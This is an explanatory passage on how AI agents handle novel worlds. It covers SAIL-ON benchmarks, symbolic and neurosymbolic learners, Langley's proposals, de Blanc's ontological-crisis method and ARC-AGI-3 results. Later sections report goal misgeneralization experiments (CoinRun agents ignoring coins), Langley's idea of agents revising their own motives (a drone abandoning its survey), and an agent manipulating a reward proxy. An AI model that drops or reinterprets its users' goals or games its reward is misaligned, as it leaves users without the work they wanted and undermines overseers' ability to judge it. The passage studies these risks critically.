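The same group, based mainly at Tufts University, also built complete agents around these ideas. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that detects and characterizes novelties so it can accommodate them. The paper focuses especially on changes that make a task impossible unless the agent uses the novelty itself, as with the rubber tree.

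In 2024, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues published a neurosymbolic architecture, meaning one that combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules. Holder and colleagues describe its components as symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision. The planner predicts the effects of each action, and when the actual effects differ, the system begins to detect and adapt to the novelty.

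Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would follow if some fact or action were different. An agent that fails to break a block with its bare hands might reason that the block would break if it held an axe, then fetch one and try again. This needs one new trial instead of thousands, but it works only if the agent's knowledge already connects axes with breaking blocks. The RAPid-Learn paper similarly says that earlier agents that revised preconditions and effects without reinforcement learning could handle only novelties they could derive from what they already knew.

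An agent can therefore use reasoning to handle a familiar tool in a new place, but it has to learn by experiment when it cannot infer a tool's effects. Holder and colleagues say that combining the two could apply to a broad range of domains, but the 2024 experiments used only PolyCraft.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, a system that learns rules to predict what each action will do. When an outcome violates a rule, WorldCloner can revise the rule after a single observation. It then trains its policy partly on imagined experience generated from the revised rules, and needs fewer real interactions than methods that rely on neural networks alone.

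WorldCloner's imagined practice reduces the amount of real practice an agent needs once it can predict the new world, while RAPid-Learn's focused exploration helps it find the informative event in the first place. An agent that has never placed a tap next to a rubber tree could not learn to get rubber through imagined practice alone, because it has no outcome from which to write a rule. *NovelGym* could host a fair comparison, which would give all these agents the same changes and count their interactions until recovery.

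### What the environment had already named

In RAPid-Learn's rubber tree example, the environment gives the agent a name for the new object, a new action called "place-tree-tap", and a ready-made executor called "approach-rubber-tree". The agent identifies new objects and actions by comparing the current lists with its old ones. The paper's formal definition describes the new predicates as unknown to the agent, but the algorithm takes the enlarged lists of objects, predicates and operators as input.

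SPOTTER gets less help of this kind because it doesn't have to recognize new kinds of objects. Its planner already represents balls and doors and has a predicate for whether something is blocked.

| | SPOTTER | RAPid-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The ball is already in the model | The environment names the rubber tree |
| Small actions | The existing movements are enough | The environment adds "place-tree-tap" |
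| Predicates | The list stays the same | The algorithm receives any new ones |
| What the agent learns | A new operator and its executor | A new executor for a failed operator |

A simplified calculation shows how much the names help. Suppose the agent has 20 actions, and only one sequence of three produces rubber: approach the tree, place the tap, extract the rubber. There are 20³, or 8,000, sequences of three actions. If the planner takes the agent to the tree because the tree is a new object, two steps remain, with 400 possible sequences. If the agent then tries only the new action and the one that failed, there are four.

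Without "place-tree-tap" on its list of actions, the agent would never find a sequence that works, however long it practised. The Monopoly planner that has no action for requesting a loan has the same problem.

The names therefore solve most of the vocabulary problem in this example. The agent still has to discover how the new object and action fit together, which is a real but narrower achievement. A robot in a forest would receive only camera images, so it would first have to separate the tree from its surroundings and notice how it differs from other trees. It would then have to work out that the tap can stay attached to the trunk, and find the arm movements that attach it.

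The agent's choice of names matters less. It could call the tree "object 17" and still plan with it. A meaningful name mainly helps people understand the agent, although it would also help an agent that already knew something about rubber trees from another source.

### Forming a concept without a label

SPOTTER comes close to forming a concept when it invents an operator. Sarathy and colleagues describe the operator as moving the ball out of the way, but the planner has no such description. Its version of the effects is a list of seven facts:

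- The agent is next to the ball and facing it.
- Its hands are free.
- It is in the same room as the key.
- It is in the same room as the door.
- The door is locked.
- The agent is not holding the key.
- Nothing blocks the door.

Every fact in the combination was already in the planner's vocabulary, although the combination itself is new and nobody labelled it for the agent. In SPOTTER's formal problem, the set of operators can grow while the set of facts stays fixed.

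This limit matters when success depends on something the facts leave out. Suppose red balls are glued to the floor and blue balls are loose, but the planner has no predicate for colour or for being glued. The facts "a ball blocks the door" and "the agent's hands are free" are then true in both cases. If the learner's value is 0.95 with a blue ball and 0 with a red one, and both are equally common, the average is 0.475, which is below the threshold of 0.9. SPOTTER therefore cannot add the operator, even though its routine works on blue balls.

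To solve this, the agent would have to create a predicate that separates the two cases. If the detailed state includes colour, the agent could look for a feature that distinguishes its successes from its failures. "Red" would work here, but it would stop working if someone glued down a blue ball. "Cannot be moved" would be more general, but the agent could only tell whether it applied to a ball by trying to move the ball or by finding some other sign of the glue.

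A related problem occurs in image classification when a classifier confidently gives known labels to members of an unknown class. Holder and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues, which rejects inputs that may belong to an unknown class, identifies new features that better separate them from the known classes, and then trains an expanded classifier. Unlike setting a threshold on existing features, this gives the agent a new way to tell things apart.

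A program can add features by choosing a new measurement or combining old ones, but it cannot distinguish two objects if every available measurement is the same for both. Similarly, a doctor who cannot distinguish two diseases by temperature may be able to order a blood test, but only if a suitable one exists.

### Langley's case for restricting the search

An agent that may invent any predicate or operator has too many possibilities to consider. Langley (2022) argues in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that it therefore needs a strong inductive bias, a built-in restriction or preference that guides learning while the data are insufficient to decide between the possibilities. HYDRA's short list of adjustable numbers is one such restriction.

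Each precondition in SPOTTER, for example, lists facts that must be true and facts that must be false. With ten facts, an agent can require each to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible lists. If a precondition could be any rule over those facts, the agent would have to decide separately for each of their 1,024 combinations whether the action works, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. If each observation eliminated half of the candidates, the agent would need 16 observations to find the right list, but 1,024 to find the right rule.

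SPOTTER can still represent alternative conditions under this restriction. A single list cannot express "the ball is light or the agent has a lever", but SPOTTER can add two operators with the same effects, one for each case.

The agent's old expertise is one source of bias, since most of it should remain valid after a change. Langley thinks the agent needs more bias than this, and considers cognitive architectures as another source. These are theories of the parts of a mind that stay the same across tasks. Well-known architectures such as ACT-R and Soar specify how an agent stores and uses knowledge, for instance as rules with conditions and actions. But they put few limits on what that knowledge is about, so they only slightly reduce the number of models an agent has to consider.

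He proposes architectures for physical agents that also fix the kinds of content their models may contain:

- Concepts: categories of objects, and spatial relations such as "between".
- Maps: places, the objects in them, and how the places connect.
- Skills: what the agent's own actions do under given conditions.
- Processes: natural mechanisms that change objects or places over time.

Langley's example is a drone that explores the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web tangles one of its rotors, an updraft pushes it off course, and fog obscures its view. Even if its designers had foreseen none of these, the drone could add webs as a concept and updrafts as a process, and mark the fog's location on its map. These revisions would add only content of kinds the drone's model already includes.

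### Does a fixed set of categories leave the world open?

Boult and colleagues argued that any set of worlds and transformations that a procedure could enumerate forms a closed world. A language with four kinds of content is also closed in this sense, since a procedure could in principle list everything it can express. Langley anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he writes that some researchers have taken "open-world learning" to mean that the problem must be entirely unconstrained. He considers this interpretation mistaken and unrealistic.

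Langley is right that an agent can encounter an open world with a restricted language. English has a fixed alphabet, but people can use it to name things nobody has seen before. His four categories likewise allow an unlimited number of particular concepts and processes. The world stays open because the designer has not decided which of these the agent will need. The restriction does, however, limit the explanations the agent can consider.

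Whether that matters depends on how well the categories match the changes that occur. Four categories may be too few. Langley mentions that agents might also need to represent fields that vary from place to place, such as water currents or magnetic attraction, though he suggests storing them with maps. He also adds a separate kind of content for the agent's motives.

Social changes are a harder case. When Monopoly players become able to lend each other money, a loan creates an obligation to repay it. This debt doesn't fit any of Langley's four categories for physical agents, which cover object categories, places, the agent's skills and natural processes. His 2019 list of environmental changes included social norms and other agents' beliefs, but these have no obvious place in the four categories either. The agent could treat each debt as an abstract object, but its concepts would then have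 to refer to more than observed features and spatial relations.

Langley presents his proposal as a guide to research and tests no agent that uses it. SPOTTER's results offer some indirect support, because its planner and its restricted form of preconditions helped it solve the puzzles with far less experience than the other learners. But SPOTTER's vocabulary could already describe those puzzles. To measure how much a bias limits an agent, researchers would need to test it on changes that fall outside the bias, such as the glued balls, and compare it with an agent that could invent the missing predicate.

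### Language models and unfamiliar games

A large language model could offer a less restrictive bias because it is trained on human text, which describes far more kinds of objects and actions than any planner's model. If a prompt describes a rubber tree that has just appeared, the language model might immediately suggest placing a tap in the trunk, and a planner could then test the suggestion in one trial. Holder and colleagues expect language models to help open-world agents bring in outside knowledge and reason about new situations, and they call for research that combines these models with real-time sensor information.

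This would work best where the new world resembles the one people have written about. In a game where rubber came from stones, the same knowledge would lead the model to the wrong action. An experiment could rename the rubber tree "object 17" to test whether the model's advantage depended on the label. If the model still recovered quickly, it must have learned from what happened in the game.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes much of the help that labels provide. An AI system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and goal by acting. People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

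The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, the shared software that connects each model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available during a game. The difference suggests that learning unfamiliar rules depends on both the underlying model and how the system keeps track of what it has already seen.

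These scores are strong evidence that AI systems can now learn some unfamiliar rules without being given names for them. They do not measure novelty handling in SAIL-ON's sense, because an ARC-AGI-3 player knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar. It has no reason to trust an old model and no change to detect. ARC-AGI-3 could also test novelty handling if a game's rules changed without warning after the system had mastered them. The results could then show whether the system noticed the change and kept the rules that still applied.

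## When the goal's own terms stop fitting the world

An agent can learn every new object and rule in its world and still not know what its task requires. Its model predicts what will happen, and its goal determines which outcomes are wanted. More observations can correct a wrong model, as when the Monopoly agent replaced the $50 jail fine with $23, but improving the model does not settle what the goal means when one of its terms no longer refers to anything definite.

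### Crates that merge and split

Suppose a warehouse robot must deliver every intact crate to a loading dock. There are four crates, each holding one load of goods, and the robot carries one box at a time. One day, crates left touching start to fuse into one larger sealed box, and a crate turned on its side starts to split into two smaller sealed boxes with half a load each.

The robot experiments until it can predict both effects perfectly. It then knows exactly which boxes will stand on the dock after any plan:

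| Plan | Trips | Boxes delivered | Unchanged crates delivered | Loads delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the crates apart | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Merge all four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Split each crate once | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

If the task is to deliver as many boxes as possible, the robot should split the crates. If only unchanged crates count, it should keep them apart. If the loads are what count, it should merge the crates and save three trips. Before the change, the three counts were always equal, so past deliveries don't show which one the designers meant.

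The original wording does not help, because a robot can satisfy it without making a trip. If a merged box is not a crate, a robot that merges all four crates has no intact ones left. It has then delivered "every intact crate", because in standard logic a statement about every member of an empty group is true.

A common formula for choosing between plans shows where the gap lies:

value of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

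The model supplies the probability of each outcome, and the goal supplies its value. The robot may know for certain that merging will put one large box on the dock, but that box could be worth 1, 0 or 4. Studying the merging process further won't determine which.

A richer model could include the customer. If all four crates hold grain for one mill, the robot could predict that the mill will accept a merged box. If each holds medicine for a different household, it could predict complaints. But these predictions guide the robot only if it is already trying to do what the customer would accept. The written goal mentions only crates, so someone would first have to replace that goal.

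Feedback can also settle the question. Suppose two of the crates merge and the robot delivers everything. The dock now holds three boxes, two of them unchanged crates, with four loads inside them in total. A reported score of 3 would show that boxes count, 2 that only unchanged crates count, and 4 that loads count. Choosing between these readings is then like repairing a model, because one observation eliminates the wrong candidates. However, whoever wrote the scoring software, rather than the robot, decided what the task means.

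### Goal novelty in SAIL-ON

Whether SAIL-ON tested this kind of reinterpretation depends on whose goals changed, who computed the score, and what the agents were told. In its solicitation, DARPA focused the program on errors in an agent's model of the external world, but its examples of novelty included changes to a game's objectives. It suggested tracking an agent's performance against the number of chess moves since the objective changed. It also listed goal reasoning, in which an agent generates and chooses its own goals, as a possible approach.

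The program's final classification, which Holder and colleagues present, defines goal novelty as a change in the objectives of external agents, the same definition Doctor and colleagues gave in 2023. In the chess example, a player must capture one piece of each type to win, but it is unclear whether this applies to both players or only to the opponent. If it applies only to the opponent, it fits the definition, and the tested agent still aims for checkmate while defending against a new threat. If it applies to both players, it also changes the tested agent's own task.

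The Angry Birds implementation in *NovPhy* is clearer. An external agent called Air Turbulence normally pushes passing objects up. After the goal novelty, it pushes them down, which hinders rolling on flat surfaces but helps on some slopes. The player's goal is still to kill all the pigs, and the test software records the score and whether the player passed each level. The researchers told only the learning agents when the change began.

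*NovPhy*'s goal novelty, which reverses the turbulence's push, may need only a simple repair. Suppose the turbulence normally pushes up with a force of 5. The action novelty, a stronger push, might change this to 8, and the goal novelty might change it to −5. A planner with a term for the force would correct one number in either case, without representing the turbulence as having a goal. People did equally well with either change, and the best of the three adaptive agents did only somewhat worse with the reversed push than with the stronger one.

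The other domains provide less evidence:

- CartPole: the experiment by Boult and colleagues did not include goal novelties. Balls that began to attack the cart could be described as having a new goal, but the experiment classed this as a change in their actions. The evaluation team controlled the hidden tests, and performance was always the share of time that the pole stayed balanced.
- Scenario Zero: in the example by Chadwick and colleagues, only the missile launchers' aim changes. The jet's own mission and the scale for scoring it stay the same.
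- Monopoly: Baker reports that Kejriwal mentioned altering the game's objective as one possible novelty in 2020, which does not establish that anyone tested it. *NovPhy* describes the Monopoly simulator's novelties as coming from the first three types, which are objects, agents and actions.

Since every agent eventually had to handle all eight types in three domains, evaluators must have used goal novelties outside Angry Birds too. The evidence here does not show how they implemented these novelties in Monopoly, PolyCraft or ViZDoom. Some may have changed the tested agent's own winning condition.

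Even then, the agent would probably have had help. Holder and colleagues write that agents in the interactive domains were given their goals and received feedback as they acted. DARPA had asked each agent team to specify the feedback it needed, such as the result of a hand of cards, and to explain how it would keep explicit hints to a minimum. A chess agent that lost without being checkmated could use this kind of feedback to search for a new winning condition. That ability would be useful, but the agent would be discovering a rule the evaluators had already chosen.

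The documented tests therefore show agents adapting to changes in other agents' aims while their own task stayed fixed. They provide no evidence that an agent could reinterpret its task when the original terms no longer fit the world.

### Langley's case for revising motives

Langley argues that a complete theory of open-world learning must also cover changes in what an agent values. He separates descriptive knowledge, which an agent uses to predict events, from motives, which assign value to situations and activities under particular conditions. Motives are more general than goals. For example, a drone with a motive to keep its battery charged might form the goal of reaching a particular charging station by noon.

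Motives refer to the agent's model of the world, so a change in the world may affect them. Langley's example is an Olympic runner who injures a knee and no longer has a realistic chance of winning. The runner could keep entering the same races or learn to value something else, such as golf or mentoring young athletes. Langley asks whether a drone should make a similar change if damaged rotors prevent it from completing its mission.

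He calls this "unexplored territory" and suggests several ways an agent could do it:

- Lower its expectations when it can no longer reach its old level of performance, or raise them when it can do better.
- Change the value of an existing motive, or the conditions under which the motive applies.
- Form new motives around newly learned concepts and skills.
- Copy motives that it infers from other agents' behaviour.

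Langley considers such changes more central to autonomy than revisions to a model of the environment. People can change their own values in this way, and he regards them as perhaps the most autonomous agents. This supports including motives in a theory of autonomy, but it does not show that people should want machines that can change their own values.

Langley's examples also differ from the crate case. After the runner's injury, "winning the race" still means the same thing, but the runner can no longer do it. The warehouse robot can still deliver boxes, but its goal does not determine which deliveries count. The robot would have to change its criteria for what counts as a crate rather than lower its expectations, and Langley gives no rule for choosing the right change.

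### Whose goal is it?

The main objection to self-revised goals is that an agent may abandon what its users wanted. Unlike the runner, who chooses his own goals, a drone is sent to do a job for other people. Suppose they ask it to survey 100 km of river, and damage cuts its range to 40 km. They might want it to survey the nearest 40 km, survey the 40 km most likely to flood, or return for repair. If it instead adopts the goal of photographing birds where it landed, it can achieve that goal without doing anything its users wanted.

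Langley recognizes part of this danger. If an agent can change its criteria for success, no external measure can be used to judge it by those criteria, and it might give every situation a high value. He suggests allowing only gradual changes, but these can still add up to a large one. If the drone may lower its target by 5% a day, a target of 100 km could fall to about 21 km after 30 days. Langley accepts that other constraints may be necessary.

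Forbidding all revision keeps a goal's text the same, but the text can still acquire a new meaning by accident. When a merged box reaches the dock, the robot's software will still treat it as a crate or not, perhaps according to whether the box resembles the crates in its training images, a rule the designers never chose for merged boxes.

The robot would do better to tell its users that "crate" now has several possible meanings and ask which one they want. While it waits, it can look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. For example, if it keeps the crates apart, it delivers four under every meaning and can still merge or split them later. Such an action may not exist if the crates merge before the robot can separate them, and an underwater vehicle may be unable to contact anyone. In those cases, the users would need to have explained the task's purpose in advance, or the agent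 would need another way to carry its goal over to the new model.

### De Blanc's translation method

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a mathematical method for doing this. He uses "ontology" for an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its original goal may have no clear meaning. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a new way to evaluate the room.

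An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model changes. The warehouse robot would try to raise its reported score. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the outside world. A reward is only a proxy for what they want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

His method instead translates a utility function, which gives each state of the old model a numerical value. It applies to models with a finite number of states, and works as follows:

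1. Describe each model with tables. For every action, one table (T) gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A further table (A) gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Look for a map, φ, that translates each new state into one or more old states with probabilities. Look for a second map, ψ, in the opposite direction.
3. Test the maps on predictions. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. It should match the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model.
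4. Check that translated states also lead to the same observations.
5. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total mismatch is

sum over actions of [D(T₁, ψT₀φ) + D(T₀, φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ)

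where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the states. The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description, because his printed formula multiplies tables of incompatible sizes.

### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

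His program started from random maps and improved them step by step. This can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

| Place in the new model | Translation into the old model | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Place 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Place 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Place 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | Place 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Place 4 (right end) | 1 |

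The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, which de Blanc considers the most natural answer. He allows that someone could make a strained case for the place before it, since the corridor turned out to be longer than expected.

The method matched the right ends without needing the names of the places, because the ends look the same to the agent and respond in the same way to its movements. The translation lost little information. For example, translating the old place 2 into the new model and back gives place 2 with a probability of 85%.

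The corridor is an easy case because "the right end" is just as definite with five places as with four. If the goal had been to stand at place 2, the same map would give the new place 2 a value of 1 and the new place 3 a value of about 0.5. The agent would have a clear preference, but the 0.5 would come only from the fit between the two models, not from anyone's decision that the middle of the corridor was half as good as place 2.

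This matters more with the crates. Suppose the old model has states with zero, one or two crates on the dock, worth 0, 1 and 2. The new model adds a state with one merged box, made from two crates. If the robot has a camera that counts boxes, the merged box looks like one crate. The first observation term in the formula is then zero if the map translates the new state into "one crate", and 0.69 if the map gives "one crate" and "two crates" equal probability, so the term favours a value of 1. If the robot has a scale instead, the merged box weighs as much as two crates, and the same term favours a value of 2.

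The terms for actions could outweigh this, but they also depend only on how the models behave. The formula does not account for a customer who wants two separate parcels, so the method can give the robot a consistent goal that its users did not intend.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and hopes it will prompt better ones. The method takes too much computation for large models, and both models must use the same actions and observations. He leaves continuous models, replaced sensors and time steps of different lengths to later work. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, which could help designers who want an agent to serve human values.

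### Competence with the wrong objective

The crate and corridor examples assume that the agent starts with the right goal, but a reinforcement learner may never have had it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem. Holder and colleagues cite the paper among examples of AI systems failing where people can adapt.

In one experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the reward which one the agent was learning. When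 they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

In another experiment, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it did not need.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner even though it was losing reward.

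These agents were trained for simple games, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but not how often it happens in today's AI systems. The experiments also differ from the crate problem, because the designers knew exactly what a coin was and the coin was still there after the change. But the cause is similar. Two objectives had coincided in all the agent's past experience, and the change separated them.

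### What a recovery score can reveal

SAIL-ON's recovery measures compare task scores before and after a change. The Conversation's *Embrace the unexpected* gives the example of a Monopoly agent that wins 80% of its games before a novelty and 25% after. The simulator would flag this agent as having a lot of room to improve, but the drop does not show whether the agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose.

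Suppose three agents reach the coin in 90% of normal CoinRun levels, and then the coin moves. These figures are illustrative:

| Agent | Reaches the coin | Reaches the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the change | 88% | 90% |
| Pursues the wrong objective | 20% | 90% |
| Fails at the obstacles | 20% | 25% |

A score based on the coin separates the first agent from the other two but gives those two the same result. The second column shows that one of them has the wrong objective and needs a better goal, while the other fails at the obstacles and needs better skills.

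An evaluation can also fail to detect that an agent is pursuing the wrong objective. If the evaluators had scored "reaches the end" as a convenient substitute for "gets the coin", the second agent would have received a perfect recovery score. It would also have scored well if they had left the coin at the end and changed something else, such as gravity. A recovery score can therefore reveal a wrong objective only if the novelty makes pursuing it lead to a different result from pursuing the intended one, and the evaluators score the intended one.

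The crate task can't be scored until someone decides what counts as a delivery, but an evaluator could still test whether an agent recognizes the ambiguity. The agent would learn how crates merge and receive no score. It would be told that the crates hold grain for one mill, that they hold medicine for four households, or nothing about their purpose. An agent that understood the purpose could merge the grain crates and keep the medicine crates apart. If it wasn't told the purpose, it should ask before merging anything.
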